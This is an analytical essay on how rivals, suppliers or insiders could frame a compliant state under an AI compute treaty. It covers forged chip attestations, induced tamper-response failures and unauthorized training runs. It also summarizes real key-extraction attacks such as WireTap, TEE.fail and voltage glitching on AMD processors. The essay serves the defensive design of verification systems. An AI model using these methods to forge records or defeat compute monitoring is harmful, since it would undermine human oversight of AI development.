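# Framing a State for Violating an AI Treaty by Tampering with Its Chips

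## How a chip could report a treaty violation, and who might want a false report

Developers produce an advanced AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips in data centers work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are hard to copy or move across borders unseen, and a handful of companies dominate their production. For these reasons, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls hardware a promising place to check what AI developers do.

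Governments that signed an international agreement on large training runs would need a way to check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options, which range from inspectors who count chips and install cameras to chips that report on themselves. Self-reporting chips reduce the need for foreign inspectors to enter a facility, but they also give people a reason to tamper with the reports. A state might do so to hide a violation, and a rival government or a disgruntled engineer might do so to make a compliant state appear to have broken the rules.

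The inspected state is the one whose chips are under examination (the "prover" in technical papers). The verifier is the body that receives and judges the evidence, and its verdict is a finding of compliance or noncompliance. Framing a state means deliberately causing a false verdict of noncompliance against it. No treaty that uses chips of this kind is in force, so nobody has yet been able to frame a state under one.

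### One rule, from the chip to the verdict

A simple treaty rule would require states to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before carrying it out. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and strategy, works through nearly the same rule as an imagined agreement between the United States and China. In this section, the limit is 10²⁶ operations, above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their models to the government.

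The limit is large. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That is about a month on 100,000 chips, or nearly 8,000 years on one.

First, some component has to record how many operations the chip performs, which other chips it exchanges data with, and perhaps where it is. This component could be part of the chip or a separate secure processor beside it. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal that uses a separate processor of this kind, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips the chip communicates with.

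A memory snapshot is enormous and may contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the component would compute a hash of it, a short string, often 256 bits, that a fixed public procedure derives from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good procedure nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The inspected state can hand over the hash and keep the file. If a dispute arises later, the state produces the file, the verifier recomputes the hash, and both sides can see whether anyone has altered the file since the hash was handed over.

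A hash does not show who made it, so the chip uses a digital signature, which depends on a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The chip combines the secret key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A match shows only that the signer of those exact bytes was able to use the secret key. The message may still be false, and the signer may have used a stolen copy of the key.

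An attestation combines these parts into a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software or settings it is running. The chip signs with a secret attestation key, and the manufacturer supplies a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine product. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs that number along with its identity and the hashes of its software, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The sensitive steps can take place inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor meant to protect data and code even from the machine's owner. Nvidia sells a version of this under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

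The inspected state's own network then carries the signed reports out of the building. The operator can delay or drop a report but cannot edit it without invalidating its signature. In the War on the Rocks scheme, the reports go to a jointly governed technical secretariat, which compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests noncompliance, the secretariat requests "managed access", a limited inspection. The parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

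Much of this does not exist yet. Attestations from AI chips now on sale report whether a chip is genuine, along with its model, firmware and security settings at the time of the request. They contain no record of past work, so a chip can pass the check regardless of what it ran earlier. A treaty would need additional mechanisms, such as a protected counter or a log of jobs. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research and development first.

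Even with that machinery, a verifier would seldom observe a violation directly. More likely, it would subtract the work it had checked from the total the chips could have done, and see whether enough was left for a forbidden run. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a site keeps a registry of its chips' work, and the verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The site then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and our imagined forbidden run needs about 8 percent of them. If more than that share lacks a checked explanation, the site can no longer clear itself by this method, even though nobody has found a forbidden run.

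### Three forms of framing

A forged record has a valid signature but gives false evidence of a violation. To make one, a forger needs either a copy of an attestation key or control over whatever supplies measurements to the signing component. The first route is plausible because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from commercial processors.

A single stolen key would not be enough to fake a convincing record of the forbidden run, because it can sign records for only one chip, and one chip would need millennia to complete the run. The forger could collect thousands of keys, or steal a manufacturer's key and issue certificates for chips that do not exist. Or the forger could tell a smaller lie that starts an inquiry, such as a false location. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake the chip's location. They have in mind an owner hiding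 a chip that has moved, but an outsider with the key could also make a chip that never left its declared hall appear to respond from an undeclared location.

Forging the signature without the secret key would require breaking the mathematics behind it. In late 2026, eight large technology companies issued a joint statement urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes built to withstand quantum computers, according to thezvi's commentary newsletter *AI #197*. The White House maintained that recent discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is unclear whether those discoveries affect the signature schemes in AI chips.

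In an induced failure, the attacker makes a compliant chip fail or miss its attestation, leaving the verifier unsure why. The attacker doesn't need to sign anything false. They might cut the chip's connection or use fault injection, which means disturbing a chip physically or through its memory so that it makes errors. They could also trigger the tamper response, an automatic reaction to suspected tampering such as erasing keys or disabling the chip. One version of FlexHEG puts the hardware in an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects interference. An attacker who can set off that enclosure leaves a destroyed chip, a gap in the records and signs of tampering inside the inspected state's building.

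Chips sometimes fail without sabotage, so a sensible verifier expects some to stop reporting, and a handful of dead chips would probably lead to a repair ticket. In the example above, the saboteur would have to push the unexplained hours past 8 percent of the year, or pick chips and times that look suspicious for some other reason.

In an unauthorized run, the state's chips really do perform the forbidden computing, but the state did not order it. Every measurement is accurate and every signature is genuine. An intruder would struggle to hide a whole month of work on 100,000 chips from the people who run them. Extending a legal run would be easier. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, and so does not declare it. Someone who secretly extended the run by about 11 percent would put the laboratory's government in breach, because the imagined US-China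 rule forbids the run itself, whoever ordered it. The government would have to concede that the run happened and then persuade the verifier that it was not responsible, which is a much worse position than having to disprove a forged record.

### Who might do it

The other main party to the treaty has the most obvious motives for wanting a false report. War on the Rocks observes that a state has little incentive to take part in monitoring if it expects a large AI lead to bring it a lasting advantage. If such a state has already joined the treaty, it can leave with less political damage when the other side appears to have cheated first.

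The rival might also want the inspection itself. When Washington and Moscow negotiated over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections were also opportunities for espionage. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under its limit could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work. A party able to produce ambiguous alarms at will could choose when those inspections happened. However, the rival lacks easy access to the chips, so it has to break in over a network, recruit an insider, or reach the chips before delivery.

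The last route is through the supplier, which can alter a chip, and may install its keys, before the customer receives it. O'Gara and colleagues list TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design and ASML among the makers of manufacturing equipment, and note that the companies dominating the supply chain are mostly based in countries allied with the United States. China's suppliers therefore overlap with its rivals. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

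A chip company has little commercial reason to frame its own customers, since discovery could ruin it. The likelier culprit is a government that compels the company, or an employee or intruder who obtains its signing keys. China could reduce the danger by using its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has remarked on how few Nvidia H200 processors Chinese buyers order while they build a domestic alternative, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But an American verifier would then have to trust attestation keys that a Chinese manufacturer installed, giving the United States reason to suspect the chips' reports instead.

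The verifier's staff cannot forge a signature unless they hold keys, but they can discard a report that arrived on time or corrupt the list of approved software hashes so that a legitimate chip fails its check. A jointly governed secretariat would presumably employ people from both countries, and a staff member might still be working for their home government. Staff could also be bribed or blackmailed.

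A third state might want a false report in order to wreck an agreement that locks in the lead of two larger powers, or to set those powers against each other. Gaining access to the chips may be easier than it seems, because a real treaty would depend on other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services. If the inspected state rents machines abroad, the host country has access to the hardware.

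Insiders, such as engineers who schedule jobs, technicians who replace boards and contractors with badges, have the best access. They may act for any of the parties above, or out of greed, grievance or dislike of the treaty. Some may want only the forbidden model and not care what the verifier concludes. That isn't strictly framing, since nobody set out to incriminate the state, but the verifier would receive exactly the same evidence.

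### When the inspected state is the victim

Writers on verification usually treat the inspected state as the attacker, with good reason. It owns the building, can spend months alone with the chips, and gains most directly from cheating. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification come from well-resourced states. O'Gara and colleagues worry about actors with a strong incentive to evade the verification mechanisms and use the chips for forbidden work. But a design that withstands the owner may not withstand everyone else, even though nobody else has such good access.

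Defenses against a cheating owner don't necessarily stop a framer, because the owner wants the evidence to look normal while the framer wants it to look bad, which is often easier. The self-destroying enclosure stops an owner from quietly opening the chip, but a saboteur could set it off deliberately. Treating silence as suspicious removes a cheater's simplest way to avoid detection, but it also lets anyone who can silence the chip cast suspicion on its owner. Hiding the chip's internal records from its owner prevents the owner from editing them, but it also prevents an innocent owner from checking them to find out what went wrong.

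The framed state's denials will not help it much, since a guilty state would also deny cheating and could fabricate its own logs and camera footage. A false verdict may do much the same harm as real cheating, because suspicion is enough to start a race even when it is wrong. O'Gara and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which developers who suspect their competitors of breaking the rules all race ahead for fear of falling behind.

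Unlike a cheat, a framed state wants the truth to come out, so it can open the data hall, surrender the chips and let outsiders question its engineers. Any test that separates framing from cheating will probably have to use that difference. However, an innocent state may also refuse inspections to protect military or commercial secrets.

### Where US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no agreement that relies on chips for verification. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"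 that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and the two governments planned a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

In mid-November the notification mechanism was not yet working, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. But in December the status of both was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post.

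When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. CNA covers a separate, domestic accord between the White House and American companies, with outside auditors and board committees as checks.

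In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues described three complementary approaches that the two countries might use, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They found that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both governments will take further research and testing.

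## What current verification designs do with an unexplained alarm

Chips break, records go missing and software misreads unusual jobs, so anyone designing a verification system has to decide in advance what the verifier should do with worrying but inconclusive evidence. Those rules matter a lot to an honest state, because if suspicion alone harms it, a rival can benefit by causing suspicion, even if the verifier eventually clears the state.

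Suppose an honest state has 100,000 chips at one site and is subject to the earlier limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run. The verifier finds that it can't confirm several weeks of records from part of the site. What happens next depends on the verification design.

### Six layers of verification and five responses to doubt

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One is security features built into the AI chips. Two more use outside devices. Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters show roughly how hard the chips worked. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and the six are largely independent, so a cheat who defeats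 one still faces the other five.

That independence also gives an honest state some protection. Someone who steals a chip's attestation key gains no control over the power meter, so a forged record of a giant run would look suspicious if the building drew too little electricity for one. Independence doesn't help against an unauthorized run, which really does draw the power and produce the network traffic. In that case, only the human layers are likely to provide different evidence. Baker and colleagues' list of employees who would know about a violation includes the officials who ordered it. If the state never decided to cheat, no such officials exist, but an investigator's failure to find them would hardly prove that.

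More layers also mean more places where a false alarm can start. Suppose each of six layers has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly accusing an honest state, independently of the others. If one accusation is enough to open a case, the state has about a 6 percent chance of facing a case each year. If the verifier waits for two layers to agree, the chance falls to about 0.15 percent, but a cheating state then needs to defeat only five layers instead of all six.

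Baker and colleagues offer five responses to findings that remain ambiguous, the mildest of which is to ask for clarification. They point to arms control, where scholars have recommended standing commissions of experts to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. Such a request puts little burden on an honest state. But a sabotaged state may not know what happened, and a cheating state would claim ignorance too.

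The next step is a focused investigation of the suspicious site, project or staff, with more random samples and more analysts. Baker and colleagues expect this to settle the matter at least partly, because investigators will either find clearer evidence of a violation or fail to find it. That is reasonable if the alarm was an accident, but if someone planted the evidence, a closer look may turn up more of it. Baker and colleagues also see a benefit in the burden of these investigations, because it gives the inspected state a reason to do its part carefully. A framed state may have been careful already, in which case the burden brings no such benefit.

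The verifier can then ask to see more than the treaty normally allows. An ordinary compliance test might output only a yes or no, to protect the state's secrets. If the verifier is suspicious, the two sides could agree to release more, and a few kilobytes may be enough to reveal an algorithm or some training data. They could also let more people read the state's declarations, and eventually let the verifier read its code. If a rival caused the alarm in order to spy, it has then succeeded, and clearing the state later won't undo the disclosure. The state could refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that a treaty might treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

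In extreme cases the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the state switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This response would help a framer most. If the example site stands idle for a month, the state loses 73 million chip-hours, slightly more than the forbidden run would have used. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, that is about $146 million. The lost time may matter more, because a rival that kept its own chips running would have gained a month on the state, and an apology would not restore the time or the money.

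A pause is still hard to give up, because a verifier that waits for certainty may act too late if a state really is training something dangerous. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for emergencies and acknowledge their high economic cost. They also advise that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action taken through verification tools that double as enforcement tools. But a framer who knows what counts as an emergency can try to imitate one.

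The last response is a penalty that is either partial or applied only with some probability. It addresses a real way to cheat, which is to build one large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones. But a patient framer could exploit the same rule by causing many small, ambiguous incidents. The honest state would be penalized a little for each one, without the verifier ever having to prove anything.

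Baker and colleagues come closest to discussing framing in a footnote about whistleblowers. They suggest paying cash rewards only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, because rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations against their employers. That should discourage employees who would lie for money, but an employee working for a rival government doesn't need the reward, and that government may also have planted the evidence that confirms the allegation.

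### What happens when someone sets off a FlexHEG enclosure

Part of the response to suspected tampering is automatic in the FlexHEG proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a monitoring processor, called the "guarantee processor". If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the tamper response erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Optionally, it also blows many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which ruins it permanently.

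An outsider who set off this tamper response would harm the state differently in the two versions. If the mechanism only erases keys, the state may be left with a chip that still computes but can no longer prove what it is doing. Such a chip would be useful for cheating, so an honest state has to show by other means that the chip stayed idle. If the mechanism also ruins the chip, the state loses an expensive machine but has a better defense, because inspectors can confirm that the chip is dead and has done no forbidden computing since it was destroyed.

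Neither version identifies who did the tampering. Nor does a simpler enclosure that only shows visible damage, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers sufficient when the treaty needs only verification and no automatic enforcement. To frame a state using this simpler enclosure, someone would only have to leave visible marks on it.

Petrie and Aarne describe sensors that could detect a break in a conducting mesh, or unusual radiation, laser light, voltage or temperature. They suggest letting each sensor in a distributed network trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one of them. This helps a framer, who needs to set off only one sensor. Petrie and Aarne also make it a design goal to keep false positives rare, but the reason they give is to avoid disrupting AI developers' work.

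The proposal by Petrie and colleagues also protects against induced failure by keeping the tamper response physically separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If engineers build it that way, an attacker can't wipe a thousand chips at once over the network and has to reach the hardware or alter it before delivery.

Blocking a chip's signals is easier than wiping the chip. In one option in Petrie and Aarne's report, each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and inspectors investigate any chip that misses a scheduled signal. Someone could trigger many investigations by cutting the site's network connection, without touching an enclosure. The honest state would still be in a fairly good position, because inspectors would find intact enclosures and working keys.

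The damage from a physical trigger depends partly on the size of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to a whole rack or more. Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 chips in a rack, so one false trigger on a rack-sized enclosure could silence all 72. But about 110 racks would have to stay silent for the entire year to reach the example's 8 percent of unexplained chip-hours, and no competent operator would leave them in place that long. A saboteur would more likely rely on inspectors finding erased keys and damaged enclosures, which look like the remains of an attempt to cheat.

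If two rival blocs build the security hardware together, one option in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc can then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to cheat. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor in them give wrong answers, and with only two processors, the disagreement doesn't show which one is at fault. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using three processors and a majority vote, but they warn in a footnote that adding suppliers may increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip.

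Aarne and Petrie also recommend assigning finished devices to customers at random, which makes it harder to aim an altered batch at a particular country. Their random testing offers less protection. Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 1 percent chance if ten are altered. A cheat would usually need to alter thousands of devices, while a framer who only wants inspectors to find something suspicious might need only ten.

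### Technical error, or malice

A third design assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes adding network taps to existing data centers. A tap computes hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The inspected state keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the state must feed the matching data into a closed auditing room on its own premises. There, computers that each side has built for itself repeat the original work, compare their results and release a short verdict.

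Parts of this arrangement would protect an honest state from a forged record. Glass splitters copy everything the verifier's tap sends out, so the state sees exactly what the verifier sees. It can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and object the same day if one is wrong. The objection isn't proof, because the state could have altered its copy. But Cankaya also wants each tap to consist of several devices from different supply chains that check one another, so a forger would have to corrupt them all in the same way. In the auditing room, nothing comes out unless both sides' computers agree, so the verifier's computer can't produce a finding against the state by itself.

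Cankaya's design copies the output to the inspected state in order to stop the verifier's equipment from leaking secrets. As a side effect, this helps against framing, but not when the framing involves an unauthorized run, because both computers would correctly show that the forbidden work took place.

The process can also break down before there is a verdict. If the repeated computation gives a different result from the original, Cankaya proposes an investigation, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical problem. There would also be an investigation if the two sides' computers produce different results. But the state fails the challenge outright if it can't produce the requested data or if the data no longer matches its hash.

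That rule is probably where the draft is most vulnerable to framing. An intruder can make the state fail by default by deleting or corrupting the right part of the archive, without forging anything. The verifier can ask for old data for as long as the hashes and the archive exist, so the state has to guard a very large archive for a long time. Backups would help, as would the ability to recreate the traffic exactly by rerunning the same work, which Cankaya offers as an alternative to storing it.

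The draft also allows for a certain number of faults. Cankaya worries that a verifier's device in the auditing room could deliberately give a wrong answer to block the joint output. The verifier would notice the missing output, and that alone could carry one bit of secret information. The two sides therefore agree on a tolerable rate of faults, and suspicion begins only above it, so one glitch doesn't make an honest state a suspect. To choose that rate, though, the parties need to know how often the equipment fails without sabotage. A saboteur who can cause faults can also push the count over the limit, and the parties can't tell from the count who caused them.

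Cankaya's draft calls the larger difficulty the attribution problem. A verifier can't tell from a mismatched hash alone whether the cause was cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software mistake. Excusing every anomaly as a malfunction leaves cheats with little to fear, but treating every bug as a violation makes the agreement collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The draft proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, that moves through increasing levels of disclosure and always ends in a finding of "either technical error, or malice".

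Those two outcomes are too few because the draft has no separate finding for malice by someone other than the inspected state. If a saboteur wiped the chips in our example, or an intruder extended a legal training run past the limit, an honest investigator would have to conclude that the cause was malice. The draft's threat model includes only two suspects, an inspected state that wants to cheat and a verifier that wants to steal secrets, so a finding that somebody caused a violation on purpose points almost automatically to the inspected state.

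Cankaya does not specify what the investigation would involve and asks experts to suggest a procedure that would satisfy both parties. The physical security assumed in the draft might help investigators, because it includes a continuous record of who enters the data center and which devices they touch. If both governments hold copies, the record could show, for example, that a contractor opened a rack the night before its keys disappeared. It would be less useful if the attack came over the network or someone altered the chip before it arrived.

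### Deterring cheats and deterring framers

Cankaya's optimism about catching cheats rests on an idea from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but badly wants to avoid being caught. The verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible for such an opponent. It has to make cheating a bad bet, which in Cankaya's summary means that

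p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss from being caught, and G is the expected gain from cheating. With a 60 percent chance of detection, a loss of 100 and a gain of 40, the cheat expects to lose 60 in order to gain 40 and should stay honest. Checks can also be cheap, because random samples need to catch only one instance.

The inequality assumes that honest states don't get punished. Suppose instead that an honest state has a probability f of being falsely convicted, because of framing or error. A cheating state runs the same risk on top of its risk of detection. Since it might have been punished even if it hadn't cheated, cheating adds only p × (1 − f) × L to its expected loss. In the example, a 5 percent risk of false conviction reduces this added loss from 60 to 57. Deterrence fails only if the risk exceeds one third, so a few false convictions would not ruin it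 in this way.

False convictions do more damage by giving guilty states an excuse. Once everyone knows that framing is possible, a state caught cheating will say it was framed, and a cautious verifier will sometimes have to drop the case. If the verifier acts on only half of the violations it detects, a cheating state's expected loss falls from 60 to 30, which is less than its gain of 40. A single well-known case of framing might have that effect. False convictions also give honest states a reason to leave the treaty, because they could be convicted even if they comply.

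The covert-adversary model fits a framer poorly, because a framer has to hide only its own part in causing the anomaly. Adding detectors makes cheating riskier but may make framing easier, since each detector is another device a framer could set off. Cankaya observes that attackers can practice in secret on copies of the equipment until a method is reliable. A framer could do the same.

Framing would therefore need its own deterrent. The chance that investigators identify the framer, multiplied by what the framer would then lose, has to exceed what the framer gains from the false alarm. If investigators can only conclude that the alarm was an error or that the inspected state is guilty, that chance is close to zero. A treaty could strengthen the deterrent by requiring investigators to consider whether an outsider caused the alarm and by setting a penalty for framing. But a treaty penalty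 would do little to deter a state that never signed or an angry engineer. For them, it may be more practical to reduce the gain by ensuring that an alarm doesn't quickly lead to a month-long pause or a look at the inspected state's code.

### Framing in the threat models and in a draft treaty

None of the threat models in these designs includes a party that aims to get an honest state convicted. Baker and colleagues treat false alarms as a flaw in a mechanism, but they consider only legitimate variation and randomness as causes. In Aarne and Petrie's list, the attackers want to get around rules on AI development and deployment or to steal a powerful model. Petrie and Aarne come closer when they warn that a state might hide weaknesses in FlexHEG devices to sabotage another country's chips, and compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This saboteur's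 goal is to slow the other country's AI work, and a false accusation would only be an added benefit.

A lower limit on training runs would make a state easier to frame. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It sets low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. The ban begins at a hundredth of the limit in our example, so a framer would need a hundredth of the computing. On 100,000 chips, an unauthorized run would cross the limit in about seven hours instead of a month. If a site that size failed to account for 0.08 percent of its yearly chip-hours, compute accounting could no longer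 rule out a forbidden run.

The same draft would prohibit any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. For little more than that, a hostile government could set up a forbidden cluster in a rented building on another country's territory and tip off the inspectors, without touching a monitored chip. A cluster that small is far too weak for a frontier training run, so a sensible verifier would first treat the discovery as a smuggling case.

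An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance, so a framer might need to convince only one of the two governments. If an alarm from a Chinese data center went to the initial council, the council's only members would be the accused state and its main rival.

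## Stolen attestation keys in the WireTap and TEE.fail experiments

To forge a record, a framer needs a signing key that the verifier trusts. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors in two experiments, WireTap and TEE.fail, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They wanted to make an unprotected machine look trustworthy. A framer can also use a stolen key to make a compliant state look guilty, but usually has to steal it from a particular chip that belongs to someone else.

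### How the researchers got the keys

A secure enclave encrypts the data it keeps in a server's memory. On the processors in these experiments, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can spot repeats. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's notice about the later experiment, the researchers used the repeats to build a dictionary matching encrypted text to plain text. They watched the traffic through an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

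WireTap, an attack on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, became public on 30 September 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand electronics. The team recovered an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They used the key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves to keep its data private. They then received a secret meant only for trusted machines, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

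Four weeks later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the method to a newer kind of memory and tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues managed with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated instrument for recording electrical signals. The Ritual employee's post gives an attack time of about 15 minutes, presumably not counting the time needed to open the server and fit the interposer.

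The researchers needed to open the server and fully control its operating system. They could do both because they owned the machines. Someone trying to frame a state would need the same physical and software access to a machine that the state is guarding.

### Why the forged reports passed

In Intel's attestation, each processor has a key that Intel has certified. That key signs a second key, which signs reports about the software on the machine. Anyone checking a report follows the signatures back to Intel and looks up whether the processor has its latest security updates.

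WireTap recovered the key that signs the reports. TEE.fail recovered the certified key above it, from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With the second key, Chuang and colleagues could create their own report-signing keys and sign any report on any computer. The Ritual employee's post describes one forged report with nonsensical software measurements that still passed at the highest level.

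On the AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that ordinary encryption software was using inside a protected virtual machine. This was a smaller result because the keys belonged to the software and didn't identify the processor.

The Intel key also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's Confidential Computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. An Nvidia chip's report shows only that a genuine chip signed it, so the main processor has to confirm that the chip is attached to that virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues forged that confirmation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI software without enclave protection and still passed the check.

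They did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. The same method probably couldn't extract one, because Nvidia's main data-center chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, leaving no memory slot for an interposer. But a treaty system that relied on the main processor to attest to the AI chips around it would have the same weakness.

### The makers' replies, and attacks on AMD chips in 2021 and 2026

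Intel replied that its product's protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

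Both companies expect the data center's owner to keep intruders away from the machines. A treaty verifier can't rely on this when a state may be cheating, because the owner is the suspect. But the assumption often holds when an outsider is trying to frame the state, since the owner's guards have reason to keep the outsider away. This protection is weakest when a chip is in transit, under repair or in a rented data hall abroad.

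Researchers had already stolen keys from chips with cheap equipment before 2025. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) described a fault-injection attack on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. They briefly disturbed the processor's voltage to make it accept their own software, which then read out the chip's keys. The equipment cost about $42. Once tuned to a chip, the attack took an average of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes to succeed, depending on the chip's generation. It worked on all three generations then on sale that offered AMD's enclave technology.

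Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of AMD's Milan processors, the third of those generations, using software alone, without touching the machine. AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this secret and changes them with each security update so that an old stolen key becomes useless. Someone with the root secret can compute the keys for every version, past or future. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Both are available through the remote management tools that data centers use. A specialist at AMD saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw the company had already disclosed.

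An intruder could plausibly use Shen and Qin's attack to steal a key without entering the building, at least on this older processor. Both versions of the attack leave evidence because they permanently alter tiny fuses in the chip. One version changes the stored secret as it reads it, until every bit has the same value. The chip would then sign with a different key from the one AMD certified, so its attestations would fail, and the thief would hold the only working copy of the original key. An investigator should be able to recognize this damage, since anyone can compute the key that such a uniform secret produces.

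### Signing a false work record

The researchers in 2021 and 2025 could use almost any processor of the right type. Secret Network checked only that some genuine, up-to-date chip had signed the report, so an attacker could buy a server and work on it at home. A treaty verifier would compare each report with a register of declared chips, so someone framing a particular state would need a key from a chip registered to that state.

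The forger would need thousands of these keys to fake a convincing record of the whole forbidden run, because a record of 10²⁶ operations within a year would have to cover about 8,000 chips.

If the treaty let each server's main processor report for eight AI chips, the forger would need only about 1,000 processors. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, plus the time to take 1,000 servers out of service and open them, and someone in a guarded data hall would notice. The software attack of 2026 might avoid opening the servers, but it needs repeated restarts, which would also be hard to miss across 1,000 servers.

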